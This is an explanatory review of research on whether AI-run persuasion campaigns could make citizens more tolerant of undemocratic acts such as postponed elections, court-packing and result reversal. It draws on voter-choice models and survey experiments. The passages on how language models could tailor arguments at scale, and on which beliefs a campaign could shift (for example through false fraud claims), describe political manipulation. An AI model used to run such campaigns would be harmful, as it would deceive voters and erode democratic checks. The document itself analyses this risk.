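# Could AI persuasion campaigns raise public tolerance for undemocratic acts by incumbents?

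## What it means for citizens to tolerate an undemocratic act

Citizens tolerate an undemocratic act when they keep supporting, or do not oppose, an incumbent who commits one. The incumbent is the person or party that holds executive power. An undemocratic act is anything officeholders do that weakens free elections, checks on the executive or civil liberties, whether or not it is legal. Political scientists study tolerance because an incumbent's plans may depend on it. A president who wants to put off an election needs legislators to approve the delay and officials to carry it out, and many of those people need voters to keep them in their jobs. The more of the president's own supporters would desert over the delay, the riskier the plan is. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can write and converse. A newer question is whether a campaign that uses them to argue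 with millions of people could make the public more tolerant of undemocratic acts.

Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, has argued that leaders and institutions often have to defend democratic norms because ordinary citizens have seldom done so reliably. Americans, for example, have a long record of weak commitment to civil liberties for unpopular groups. By contrast, the Polarization Research Lab surveyed more than 45,000 Americans and found that the vast majority in both parties strongly opposed anti-democratic actions, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans support democratic norms, elected officials don’t*. Both accounts put much of the responsibility on politicians. Public tolerance matters to the extent that politicians hold back because they expect voters to punish them, and both accounts leave open how far they do.

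### Backsliding by legal means

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by elected governments. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term more broadly, for any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy. This definition includes coups, but Bermeo found that the most blatant kinds of backsliding had become rarer. In the 1990s, five elected leaders suspended their constitutions outright to seize more power, but between 2000 and 2013 only one did, in Niger.

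A slower method, which Bermeo called executive aggrandizement, had become more common. Freely elected executives weaken the checks on their power one at a time. They make each change through some kind of vote or by legal decree, so they can present it as the people's will. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan put about two dozen constitutional changes to a referendum in 2010. Among other things, the changes let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution. Correa then persuaded the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its work.

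In 2010, Turkish voters were asked to approve a package of reforms, not to abolish judicial independence. Some of the reforms cut into the privileges of military and civilian elites whose own democratic record was poor. Many people can support a package like that, and so tolerate its undemocratic parts, without thinking they are giving anything up.

### Three acts and their lawful relatives

Postponing a scheduled election is an undemocratic act when the delay serves to keep the incumbent in office. Nicaragua's parliament did this by constitutional reform in September 2026, after plans to eliminate elections outright were rejected abroad (Miranda Aburto, 2026, *Daniel Ortega suspends this year’s elections and extends his mandate until 2028*). Nicaragua had stopped being a democracy well before then, so this was not backsliding in the strict sense. But officials also delay votes for good reasons.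 New York halted a primary election on the morning of September 11, 2001 and held it two weeks later, and it is hard to see why a committed democrat should have objected.

Court-packing is adding or replacing judges to gain control of a court. This definition depends on purpose, which governments rarely announce, so court-packing is hard to identify. The US Congress changed the size of the Supreme Court by ordinary statute several times before settling on nine seats in 1869, and a legislature may enlarge a court because the court has too many cases. A change may also be meant to undo earlier damage to a court. Przybylski (2026), in *How Poland's Judges Have Closed Nawrocki's Road to Snap Elections*, described a change at Poland's Constitutional Tribunal as a "self-repair" that the judges made on their own authority, with the support of four of the tribunal's former presidents. The change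 also closed off a way for President Karol Nawrocki to dissolve parliament, so people who wanted early elections may well describe it differently.

Result reversal is an attempt to annul or overturn an election result without valid legal grounds. The best-known recent American case is Donald Trump's effort to stay in power after losing the 2020 presidential election, which included pressuring state officials to "find" votes (News From The States, *How the US House could overturn the midterm election results*, 2026). Recounts, audits and lawsuits are lawful ways to contest a result, but they can be hard to distinguish from attempted reversal while events are under way. After Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, Trump first said he would accept the results. Within days he was sharing posts that doubted the Democrats' totals, including one that called for hand counts of paper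 ballots (Mollman, *Trump Shares Posts Questioning Midterm Election Results*, 2026). By 9 November he was asking whether anybody believed the election had been honest, a suggestion of fraud that Schneid called unsubstantiated (*Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*, 2026). Asking for a hand count is legitimate, and casting doubt on a result does not annul it, but both can prepare supporters to accept an attempt to annul one.

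Survey respondents distinguish between these steps, though less sharply than one might hope. *Democracy Hypocrisy* (Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre, 2024), a report for the foundation Democracy Fund, looked at Republicans who had said in September 2020 that it was important for the loser of the coming election to acknowledge the winner. After Trump lost, 87% of them thought it appropriate for him to challenge the results with lawsuits, but only 43% approved of Republican legislators reassigning votes to him. It would be a mistake to count the 87% as tolerating an undemocratic act, because they were mostly accepting something lawful. Approval of reassigning votes is much harder to defend.

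### Approving, excusing, voting and staying home

Surveys and commentary often treat four different responses as one. The plainest is approval, where a person thinks the act is right or that the incumbent should be free to do it. Approval can be very low for the three acts above. In States United's *Survey* (2026) of 1,570 US adults in February, 7% agreed that Trump should be able to cancel the 2026 midterm elections by executive order, and 72% disagreed. 13% agreed that he should be able to order the midterms to be held again, and about 60% disagreed. States United, an advocacy group, concluded that neither idea has a constituency. That seems right about approval, but 21% took neither side on cancelling the elections, and an incumbent may need only their indifference.

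Excusing an undemocratic act is different from approving of it. A person may concede that something bad happened but find a reason not to hold it against anyone, or may redescribe the act so that it no longer looks undemocratic. Goldman and colleagues quote the political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan, who concluded that many citizens "find ways to not perceive undemocratic behavior as undemocratic" when they agree with it politically. Goldman and colleagues' own figures on January 6, 2021, when a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol, suggest that some people excuse an act they disapprove of. In late 2022, 72% of Republicans disapproved of what had happened that day, yet 46% described the events as acts of patriotism. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of Republicans must have held both views.

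A voter can also disapprove of an undemocratic act, make no excuses for it, and still vote for the incumbent because the other party's tax policy or stance on abortion seems worse. This voter's beliefs about democracy have not changed, but the vote helps the incumbent as much as one from someone who approves of the act. Researchers study such choices with candidate-choice experiments, in which people choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned traits.

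Not protesting is the weakest evidence of tolerance among the four. After a cancelled election, people may stay home because they accept what happened, but also because they fear the police, cannot miss work, or expect that nobody else will turn up.

These distinctions matter for judging persuasion because one response can change without another changing. A message might make people slightly more approving of a larger court without changing anyone's vote. Another might keep the incumbent's voters loyal just by making the opposition look frightening, with no reference to courts and no effect on approval of a larger one.

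### Why praise for democracy is a poor guide

Most Americans support democracy when asked about it in general terms. Goldman and colleagues found that 87% called a democratic system good in surveys from 2017 to 2019, and 82% did so in November 2022. YouGov, which ran the surveys, went back to the same people under presidents of different parties. Among those who responded every time, only 27% consistently gave the pro-democracy answer to about 30 questions on political systems, checks on the president, political violence and the 2020 election result. The share was 45% among Democrats, 13% among Republicans and 18% among independents.

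That 27% needs careful interpretation because one stray answer was enough to fail. If a person gives the democratic answer 96% of the time and slips at random on the rest, their chance of answering 30 questions without a slip is 0.96^30, or about 29%. A public made up entirely of sincere but slightly careless democrats could therefore produce nearly the same figure.

The direction in which people changed their answers is better evidence. Between 2019, under President Trump, and 2022, under President Biden, about 24% of Democrats and Republicans changed their answer on whether Congress should oversee the president. Of those who changed, 83% moved in the direction that suited their party. Careless answering would not produce that pattern. On army rule and on whether democracy is preferable to other systems, fewer than half of the changes fitted the partisan pattern, so inattention or unformed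 opinion looks like the better explanation for those questions.

The swings were largest when Goldman and colleagues asked whether a president could act without Congress even where the Constitution gave him no explicit power to do so. When the scenario was that the president "knows it is the right thing to do", 61% of Republicans found this appropriate for Trump in 2019, and 15% of the same group found it appropriate for Biden in 2022. Among Democrats, the share rose from 16% to 66%. The groups were small, as the researchers acknowledge, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain swings of around 50 percentage points in opposite directions. The double standard was stronger among people with high affective polarization, meaning those who felt much more warmly towards their own party than towards the other. When the researchers added three of these scenarios to the test, the share of consistent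 democrats fell from 27% to 8%. They left out a fourth, an immediate military threat, where quick action by a president can be constitutional. Consistent authoritarians, who supported political violence or an alternative to democracy every time, also made up 8%, so most Americans were somewhere in between.

Polls from 2026 show a similar mixture. In June, 73% of Americans agreed that democracy is the best form of government, according to Ipsos' *Two in three Americans say U.S. democracy is in danger of failing* (2026). The Pew Research Center found in the spring that 69% were dissatisfied with how democracy was working in the United States, but someone firmly committed to democracy could easily be dissatisfied with its performance. The figure closest to a baseline for open support of authoritarian rule comes from Ipsos' *Americans Seek Balance of Power and Accountability in Government* (2026),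 a March survey of 1,000 adults for the Online Courtroom Project. It found that 18% favoured authoritarian rule for the United States, 6% strongly and 12% somewhat.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 18%. Ipsos drew its sample from online panels, not at random from the population, and put the uncertainty at plus or minus 3.8 percentage points. Before asking the question, it also told respondents that authoritarian governments have leaders who pick all the judges and often serve without limit, and that such governments often favour nationalistic and religious ideals over immigrants and minorities, so some people may have been responding to that last part of the description.

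Acceptance of some acts is higher than the 18%. In the same survey, 44% would let Trump suspend due process rights in at least some circumstances, and 33% would let him use executive orders to overturn or change laws passed by Congress. Yet 86% said he should have to follow court rulings he thinks are wrong. *Authoritarian Attitudes and Democratic Norms in America* (Sonder, 2026) found the same unevenness among 2,034 registered voters in May. Most opposed their own party changing election rules to handicap the other side, but most Republicans supported a president of their party issuing executive orders when Congress would not cooperate. Acceptance seems to depend heavily on which act the question names and how familiar it sounds, so a general poll is a poor predictor of the response to a particular postponement or court bill.

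### What AI adds to older propaganda

An AI persuasion campaign is an organised effort to change opinions with text or conversation that language models generate. A government, party, foreign state or private group might run one, and it might be open about using a machine or hide it. Somebody must have set the system to argue for a side, so a chatbot's straight answer to a question about a court ruling doesn't count, even if it changes the person's mind. Incumbents could already try to change opinions through state television, friendly newspapers, party workers and paid commenters on social media. Broadcasting reaches millions of people but gives them all the same message. A party worker on a doorstep can listen and reply, but only to a few dozen households in an evening, and the party has to find, train and often pay that worker.

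Language models weaken this trade-off between reach and attention. Once a system is running, holding another thousand conversations takes computing time rather than paid staff time. The system can tailor its case to each person, using data the campaign already holds or what the person mentions, and it can answer their objections, which a poster or broadcast can't do. This could matter a good deal for a postponed election, because people's doubts differ. One person may suspect that the emergency is invented, while another believes in the emergency but wants to know who chose the new date. But people still have to be willing to talk to the system, and the opposition can use the same models to argue the other way unless the incumbent can stop it.

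## How voters weigh democracy against party and policy

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) built a mathematical model of voters who dislike an undemocratic act but may still vote for the politician responsible. They tested it on American voters, using vote choice to measure tolerance. The model separates the beliefs that a persuasion campaign could try to change.

### The model and its swing voter

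In the model, voter i's payoff from candidate j is:

uᵢⱼ = −Σₖ αₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² − δMⱼ

The first part is about policy. For each issue k, xᵢₖ is the voter's preferred position, xⱼₖ is the candidate's platform, and αₖ is how much the voter cares about the issue. Because the distance is squared, a platform twice as far away counts against the candidate four times as much. Party loyalty can be included as one more issue.

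In the second part, Mⱼ is how undemocratic the candidate is (the M stands for "manipulation"), and δ, the democracy weight, is how much the voter cares about democratic conduct. The minus sign in front of δ means that all voters dislike undemocratic conduct, including the candidate's own supporters.

Suppose there is only one issue, and candidate 1 stands to the right of candidate 2. A voter whose favourite position is x chooses candidate 1 when:

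−α(x − x₁)² − δM₁ ≥ −α(x − x₂)² − δM₂

When the squares are multiplied out, the x² terms cancel, which leaves:

x ≥ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + δ(M₁ − M₂) / [2α(x₁ − x₂)]

The swing voter is indifferent between the two candidates. If the candidates behave equally well, M₁ − M₂ is zero and the swing voter stands halfway between the platforms. If only candidate 1 does something undemocratic, the swing voter's position shifts to the right. People between the halfway point and the new swing voter prefer candidate 1's policies but vote for candidate 2. People further to the right stay with candidate 1. They may care about democracy as much as the people who left, since δ can be the same for everyone, but they would lose more on policy by switching.

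A campaign on behalf of candidate 1 could try to change three quantities. It could try to lower δ by arguing that democratic rules matter less than people think. It could raise the perceived policy stakes, α(x₁ − x₂), by making the issue seem more important or the other party more extreme. Or it could shrink the perceived gap in misconduct, M₁ − M₂, by arguing that the act was harmless or that the other side does the same. Graham and Svolik treat misconduct as a fact about the candidate, but voters can respond only to the misconduct they perceive, so M has to mean perceived misconduct when the model is applied to persuasion.

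### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Voters are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Candidate 1's platform is at 0.5 and candidate 2's is at −0.5. The policy weight α is 1 and the democracy weight δ is 0.2.

If neither candidate does anything undemocratic, each gets 50% of the vote. If candidate 1 commits an undemocratic act, M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 0, and the swing voter's position moves from 0 to 0.2 / (2 × 1 × 1) = 0.1. Candidate 1 keeps the voters between 0.1 and 1, who occupy 0.9 units of a line 2 units long, or 45% of the vote.

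| What voters believe (illustrative) | Swing voter | Undemocratic candidate's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only candidate 1 acted undemocratically | 0.10 | 45% |
| The same, with δ cut by a tenth to 0.18 | 0.09 | 45.5% |
| The same, with platforms at −0.6 and 0.6 | 0.083 | about 45.8% |
| The same, with candidate 1's perceived misconduct halved | 0.05 | 47.5% |
| Candidate 2 is equally guilty | 0 | 50% |

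The table compares a small cut in δ with a large cut in perceived misconduct, so it does not show that misconduct is the easiest quantity to move. Because the formula multiplies the two together, halving δ would also give 47.5%, as would doubling the distance between the platforms. Which of these changes a campaign could bring about depends on how people respond to arguments, which the formula does not model.

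In the formula, lowering δ or raising the stakes can bring candidate 1 back towards 50% but never above it. Candidate 1 can pass 50% if the misconduct gap changes sign. For example, if voters come to believe that candidate 2 is the only offender, the swing voter moves to −0.1 and candidate 1 gets 55%. This is one reason a false accusation of election fraud might appeal to an incumbent.

The result also depends on where the voters are. With half as many people near the centre, candidate 1 would lose only 2.5 percentage points for the same act. Graham and Svolik (2019), in the appendix to their paper, proved more generally that the more voters cluster at the two ends, the fewer of them always choose the more democratic candidate. They also showed that punishment is weaker when the same candidate is closer to a voter on every issue. Someone who prefers one party's tax policy and the other's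 immigration policy gives up less by switching.

### How American voters chose

Graham and Svolik ran their candidate-choice experiment in August and September 2018. Each of 1,691 American voters made 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in traits such as age, profession, party, and economic and social policy. In seven of the choices, one candidate also held an undemocratic position. Some of these candidates supported a redistricting plan that gave their party extra seats despite a decline in the polls. Others said that a governor from their party should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party, ban protests, or prosecute journalists. In four choices, both candidates held dull positions, such as having served on a committee that set the legislature's schedule.

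Graham and Svolik wanted violations that politicians from either party might plausibly attempt. They give the example of Martin O'Malley, the former Democratic governor of Maryland, who admitted that he had intended to move a US House seat from the Republicans to the Democrats when the state redrew its districts in 2011.

An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50.0% to 38.3%. That is a loss of 11.7 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the votes the candidate would otherwise have received. But many of the random pairings were unlike real elections, such as those with two Democrats or with a Republican to the left of a Democrat. When Graham and Svolik looked only at contests where a Republican faced a Democrat and was to the Democrat's right on both policy issues, the loss fell to 3.5 points.

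The model predicts the drop from 11.7 to 3.5 because, when one candidate offers both a voter's party and their preferred policies, voting for the other candidate means giving up all of them.

A loss of 3.5 points can still decide an election. If those votes go to the opponent, the margin changes by about 7 points, so an undemocratic position would defeat a candidate who would otherwise win by less. Few American legislators face such close races. Only 5.1% of US House districts had margins below 6.9 points in 2016, and 15.2% did in 2018. But even a small change in tolerance could matter for a president who expects a near-even national vote.

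Graham and Svolik also measured how many people would desert their own party. In contests between the parties, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate when both candidates held neutral positions. When their own candidate held an undemocratic position, 54.8% did. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, or 13.1% of the people who would otherwise have stayed loyal. Graham and Svolik describe this as 13.1% of respondents, but they calculated it from those loyal voters only. An undemocratic position drove away 34.1% of the people who had been willing to vote for the other party's candidate.

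Independents who leaned towards a party deserted an undemocratic candidate of that party in large enough numbers to defeat him, but most strong partisans did not. Primaries are at best a partial solution. They let voters punish a candidate without helping the other party, and the penalty was somewhat larger in contests within a party (13.3 points) than between parties (10.4 points). But the people who punished an undemocratic Democrat most severely were Republicans, and most states don't let them vote in Democratic primaries.

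Voters seemed to punish some undemocratic positions somewhat more than others. Candidates who proposed prosecuting journalists lost 16.1 points, and those who proposed ignoring court rulings lost 14.1. Those who supported banning protests or governing by executive order lost a little over 10 points each. Respondents punished candidates more for a conviction for underpaying taxes, or for reports of several extramarital affairs, than for the undemocratic positions.

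### How large is the democracy weight?

Graham and Svolik used the choices to estimate how much weight respondents gave each consideration. Democracy received about 18%, compared with 33% for social policy, 27% for economic policy and 22% for party. This 18% is close to the δ of 0.2 in the worked example only by coincidence. The 18% is a share of the total weight after the researchers put the four considerations on a common scale, while the 0.2 has meaning only relative to an α of 1 and platforms one unit apart. The weights also depend on what the invented candidates proposed, and could have been different with more extreme tax policies or more serious violations.

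The researchers then let voters judge their own side more leniently. They multiplied δ by (1 − π) whenever the candidate belonged to the voter's party. At π = 0, voters would treat both parties equally, and at π = 1, they would punish only the other party. The researchers estimated π at 0.48, which means partisans counted a violation by their own side about half as heavily. In the worked example, if the voters deciding whether to leave candidate 1 had a π of 0.48, the candidate's share would rise from 45% to about 47.4%.

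The choices alone can't show what produces π. Partisans might see the violation clearly and decide to care less about it, or they might not see much of a violation. Both explanations predict the same votes, because δ and M always appear multiplied together. When Graham and Svolik replaced their own classification of the acts with each respondent's rating of how undemocratic they were, the results hardly changed. But respondents gave those ratings one to three weeks earlier, when they were judging practices and not candidates. Someone might condemn a practice in general but see it differently when a candidate they like proposes it.

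### An assault on the eve of an election

In May 2017, Montana held a special election for its only seat in the US House. The evening before, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian* who was asking him about health care. The state's three largest newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. Most Montanans had already voted by absentee ballot, so Graham and Svolik could compare people who voted before the assault with people who voted after it and could have known about it.

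Because absentee and election-day voters may differ in many ways, the researchers compared how much each group's support for the Republican candidate had changed since the November 2016 election. If support in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra change among election-day voters was the effect of the assault. In 87 precincts across five counties, that effect was a loss of 3.6 percentage points among election-day voters. Gianforte lost most in politically mixed precincts and less in strongly Republican ones.

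He won the seat by 50.2% to 44.1%. About 73% of ballots were absentee, so he probably lost only about 1 point overall because of the assault. If absentee voters had known and reacted the same way, he would still have won, but very narrowly, with 50.6% of the two-party vote by a rough calculation.

The Montana evidence is valuable because the candidates and votes were real, but it is weaker as evidence about democracy. Graham and Svolik interpret the assault as a sign of disrespect for a free press, but accept that voters may simply have thought a man who attacks a reporter is unfit for office. Gianforte was also not an incumbent using the powers of government. The 3.6 figure is close to the 3.5 points from the realistic match-ups, but the two measure reactions to different things, so their closeness doesn't confirm either one.

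### Do partisans see the act as undemocratic?

People who reinterpret an act they like as democratic never face the trade-off in the model. Krishnarajan (2022) argued in *Rationalizing Democracy* that this is common, and tested it in late 2020 on about 3,300 Americans. They read about things an unnamed senator had done or proposed. For example, one version of a proposal would reduce immigration, while another would also ban vocal pro-immigration activists from protesting in public spaces. Left-wing versions had the same structure with the policy reversed. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the senator's behaviour made the country more or less democratic.

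Respondents judged undemocratic acts much less harshly when they shared the senator's politics. Among left-wing respondents, 62% said an undemocratic act by a right-wing senator made the country much less democratic, but only 36% said so when the senator was left-wing. Among right-wing respondents, 51% said so about a left-wing senator and 27% about a right-wing one. For people near either end of the political spectrum, the average difference was 0.5 to 0.6 points out of a possible 4.

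Krishnarajan describes two ways people might reach these judgments. They can ignore the violation and judge by their opinion of the policy, or they can start thinking of democracy as whatever is good for the country. Respondents' written explanations fit this account fairly well. People whose ratings followed their politics wrote more about taxes, immigration, citizens and the country, while others wrote more about speech, protest and voting.

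He repeated the main parts of the experiment in 22 democracies, with more than 28,000 respondents in total, and found the pattern in most countries. It was weaker in old, well-functioning democracies than in countries with recent backsliding. Israel showed no consistent pattern, and in Taiwan and Tunisia the results for right-wing citizens were not statistically significant.

These results may not all reflect a change in what people perceive. Nearly half of right-wing respondents (48%) said that ordinary left-wing behaviour, such as proposing to admit more immigrants, made the country much less democratic, and 46% of left-wing respondents said the same of ordinary right-wing behaviour. Perhaps they believed it, but they may also have used "less democratic" to mean "bad". To guard against this, Krishnarajan first asked whether people approved of the senator, so that they could express their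 feelings separately. He also asked about the feature of democracy that each person had earlier chosen as most important. The bias remained, so respondents were probably not just using the term loosely, though some of the bias could still reflect dislike.

Similar care applies to his estimate that 66% of citizens fail to see an undemocratic act they agree with as worse than an ordinary act they oppose. It comes from average ratings at different points on the political spectrum. Where the undemocratic act isn't rated worse on average, everyone at that point counts towards the 66%, including people who did see it as worse.

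### Or do they dislike the alternative more?

Aarslew (2022), in *Why Don’t Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?*, reached a different conclusion in Denmark and Mexico. About 2,500 people in each country imagined that a named party had won the next election. Some then read that the party had paid many voters, threatened them with the loss of social benefits, or added fake ballots. Others read only that there had been more television debates than usual. Everyone rated how fair the election was, how much they liked the resulting government and how much right it had to make binding decisions.

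People rated the election as less fair and supported the government less, whichever party had cheated. On a 0 to 100 scale, average support for the government fell by 37 points in Denmark and 20 in Mexico. The separate ratings give no sign that partisans refused to see cheating by their own party, which would have kept fairness ratings high, or that they saw it but excused it, which would have kept support for the government up while fairness ratings fell.

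Whether partisans were completely even-handed depends on whether the drop in ratings is measured in percentages or scale points. In Denmark, strong supporters of a party that cheated cut their rating of it by 48%, while strong opponents cut theirs by 60%. Supporters had started from a much higher rating, so they took away more scale points. Aarslew concludes that there was no double standard, and there was nothing like the wholesale denial that some theories of partisanship predict.

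Yet many strong partisans preferred their own party's government even when it cheated. Danes strongly attached to a party rated its government about 30 scale points higher after it had cheated than strong opponents of a party rated that party's honest government. In Mexico the gap was about 38 points. When Danes rated a government's right to govern, however, the honest government came out ahead. Strong supporters rated their own cheating government 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for an honest government that people strongly disliked. So it seems possible for voters to accept that the opposing party has the better claim to office and still not want it there.

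The strength of the dislike mattered a lot. Moderate supporters of a Danish party that had cheated liked it less than moderate opponents liked an honest government. Aarslew also points out that support fell far enough in both countries that many partisans would probably have switched to another party they liked moderately well. Danes have several parties to choose from, while Americans usually have two.

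One likely reason Krishnarajan and Aarslew got different results is that Krishnarajan combined each violation with a policy, so respondents could focus on the part they liked. Aarslew asked about ballot-box stuffing, which has no policy attached. Aarslew also told people that the cheating had "become clear", and asked about the honesty of one election, which leaves less room for interpretation than a question about the state of democracy. Krishnarajan found more bias for the far-reaching proposals than for the small violations, so the difference can't be only that the acts he studied were milder.

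In practice, undemocratic acts are often bundled with policies, as in the Turkish referendum of 2010, and Krishnarajan's design probably matches those cases better. A campaign could then try to make voters see less misconduct by talking about the policy. Aarslew's results suggest that the incumbent's supporters would recognise misconduct as plain as adding fake ballots, and that in such a case the campaign would do better to make the opposition look worse.

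### When one's own party holds power

In the model, undemocratic conduct always makes a politician less appealing to voters. Studies of what political scientists call democratic hypocrisy suggest that voters can also see it as a benefit. Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, asked Americans about policies that erode democratic norms, in hypothetical scenarios where the respondent's own party was either in or out of power. They measured stated support for the policies, not vote choice. Support was higher when the respondent's own party was in power, and the difference was larger among strong partisans and people who felt threatened by the other party. An earlier draft, *Democratic Hypocrisy* (2020), also reported that Republicans approved of such policies more than Democrats did, whichever party was in power.

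Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024), in *It's Not Just Trump*, looked for the same pattern under real presidents, using surveys from 2006 to 2021 that asked whether there could ever be enough justification for the president to shut down Congress. About 11% of people whose party did not hold the presidency said yes. The share was 15.8 percentage points higher among supporters of the president's party. The pattern held for both parties and existed before Trump, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

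The gap was about 10 points when the president's party controlled Congress and about 27 when it did not. People may be most willing to shut down a legislature when it is blocking a president they like. In the model, closing the legislature then moves policy closer to what the voter wants, and this gain offsets some or all of the loss δM. The comparison uses only seven survey rounds, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

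Littvay and colleagues ran their own surveys about 16 policies that would erode democratic norms, first in August 2020 under Trump and then in December 2021 under Joe Biden. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats. Overall support was only slightly higher among Republicans (34.1%) than among Democrats (31.1%). These surveys used online panels, and most respondents rejected every policy except governing by executive order. Still, support moved in opposite directions in the two parties, as it did in Goldman and colleagues' surveys.

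### Loyal votes and cooler feelings

Votes may not capture all the damage an undemocratic act does to an incumbent. In three later US experiments, a total of about 8,800 respondents read about a party that had won an election either fairly or by undermining it. They then rated how supportive they felt of both parties and said how they would vote if the same candidates ran again two years later.

In one experiment, when respondents' own party had used misinformation or mail-in ballot fraud, the share intending to vote for the other party rose by only 6.4 percentage points. But warmth towards their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale, and warmth towards the other party rose by 8. Respondents seem to have noticed the cheating and cared about it.

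Gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) had much smaller effects, reducing warmth towards the respondent's own party by 4.4 scale points and moving about 2% of voters to the other side. When a news story about gerrymandering carried the name of a channel friendly to the respondent's party, about 3% switched sides, while the same story under an unfriendly channel's name had no detectable effect on votes. The channel's influence on people's feelings was less certain, and nearly a third of respondents couldn't remember which channel was named on the story.

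Researchers measured these feelings right after people read the text, so nobody knows whether they would last until an election. If they did, they could make supporters less enthusiastic or more willing to leave over something else. When respondents could choose an independent candidate, most of those who deserted their party chose the independent instead of the other party's candidate. Graham and Svolik similarly found that the more strongly people preferred an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to say they would abstain. Some voters may therefore punish undemocratic candidates by abstaining or voting for minor candidates, which studies of two-party vote choice would miss.

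### The limits of invented candidates

Random assignment lets researchers isolate the effect of an undemocratic position, but it requires an artificial election. Respondents saw the violation stated as fact in a short list of traits. In a real campaign, many voters would never hear about it, and others would hear that the accusation was a lie. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much voters would punish a politician.

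Nobody has ever voted for an invented candidate, put up a sign for them or benefited from a growing economy under their government. Loyalty built over several years could protect a real incumbent from a violation that would make an unknown candidate lose. State legislators also have little power, so choosing the wrong candidate may not seem serious.

Other features of the experiment could push the results in the opposite direction. Graham and Svolik chose gradual violations that legislators might get away with. Cancelling a national election could provoke a much stronger reaction than moving two seats in a redistricting plan, and an incumbent who commits one violation after another might eventually lose voters who forgave the first. A single choice between unfamiliar candidates can't measure either effect.

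*Democratic Transgressions Embedded in Reality* makes this complaint more broadly, noting that most research on tolerance concerns hypothetical behaviour by hypothetical actors. It instead uses questions based on real events in a survey covering the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. The US surveys from 2006 to 2021 also partly address the complaint, since they show partisans changing their standards under real presidents. But those surveys measured stated acceptance, which people give more easily than a vote.

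Most of these experiments also had respondents read what a politician had done and then make a choice without hearing the politician's defence or the opposition's reply. An incumbent who wanted to postpone an election would give reasons, and people's reactions might depend on whether those reasons seemed genuine.

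## When citizens accept a postponed election

The reason an incumbent gives for postponing an election affects how many people accept the delay. Plutowski and Zechmeister (2022), in *Tolerance for Postponing Elections in Crisis Conditions*, measured this effect with a question in the 2021 AmericasBarometer, a biennial survey of attitudes to democracy across the Americas. Interviewers phoned 18,794 people in 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries and asked whether the president could justifiably postpone elections. For about half of the respondents, chosen at random, the stated reason was "a public health emergency like the coronavirus". For the others, it was "a lot of violence". The question measured stated acceptance and allowed only yes or no answers.

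### Pandemics and violence

On average, 59.2% of respondents accepted postponing an election in a health emergency, and 45.4% accepted it during widespread violence. Respondents were randomly assigned the reason they heard, so the reason itself explains the gap of almost 14 percentage points. The averages weight each country equally, so Jamaica counts as much as Brazil and the figures aren't shares of the region's population.

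| Share who would accept a postponement | Health emergency | Widespread violence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 81.7% | 67.2% |
| Ecuador | 70.5% | 60.1% |
| Peru | 52.7% | 49.2% |
| Uruguay | 51.3% | 29.1% |
| Colombia | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Average of all 13 countries | 59.2% | 45.4% |

In all 13 countries, more people accepted postponing an election for a health emergency than for violence, although the difference in Peru was small enough to be due to chance. A majority accepted a delay for a health emergency in ten countries and for violence in five. But acceptance depended more on the country than on the reason. For example, Jamaicans were much more willing to accept a delay because of violence than Colombians were to accept one because of a pandemic.

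By the time respondents answered in 2021, at least 80 countries had postponed an election during the pandemic. Some of the delays were short and uneventful. The Dominican Republic delayed its general election by seven weeks, and Brazil delayed its municipal elections by six weeks after some people had proposed waiting until 2022. Bolivia's interim government delayed a general election twice during a power struggle, and the former president, Evo Morales, accused it of trying to hold on to power. The question didn't specify how long the delay would last or whether the law allowed it, so someone who answered yes could have been thinking of a delay like the Dominican Republic's or one like Bolivia's.

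In all but one of the countries, interviewers also asked whether a military coup would be justified. In a health emergency, 30.0% said yes, about half the share who would accept a postponement. When the reason was widespread corruption, 39.9% accepted a coup. A pandemic therefore seems to make people more willing to let a president stay on and less willing to let soldiers remove him. The comparison is imperfect because corruption, unlike a virus, is often a complaint about the people a coup would remove.

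Plutowski and Zechmeister offer three readings of these results. People may accept a short interruption to democracy without wanting to end it. They may want no political change in an emergency, whether from voters or the army. Or they may think a delay protects democracy, because an election is less fair when frightened voters stay at home. People who think this way are not tolerating an undemocratic act, so it would be wrong to treat the 59.2% as a measure of authoritarian feeling.

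The survey can't distinguish between these readings, but a long delay probably would. People who wanted a fair vote would have a reason to turn against the president once the danger had passed, while those who wanted no change in a crisis might accept the delay for as long as the president could persuade them that the crisis was continuing.

The order of the questions may have raised reported acceptance, because respondents heard the coup question just before the one about postponement, and a delayed election probably sounds mild after a coup. That would affect both halves of the sample alike and leave the gap between them intact. But five earlier questions about COVID-19 could have widened the gap by putting the pandemic on people's minds. Only 4.0% of the people the survey tried to reach took part, and only 1.0% did in Argentina and Bolivia. The effect of the reason is therefore better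 established than the level of acceptance in any one country.

### Fraud as a reason

Election fraud is a convenient reason for postponing an election when an incumbent has no real emergency to cite, because most voters would never see fraud for themselves and depend on what others tell them. It is harder to convince people that a deadly epidemic is under way if nobody around them is ill.

In June 2017, the researchers Malka and Lelkes asked 650 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents whether they would support postponing the 2020 presidential election if Donald Trump said it should be postponed until the country could make sure that only eligible citizens voted. According to their account in The Day (*In new poll, half of Republicans say they would support postponing election*), 52% said they would, and 56% said they would if Republicans in Congress agreed with him. Random error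 alone is around 4 points either way for a sample of this size, so the result can't be stated more precisely than "about half".

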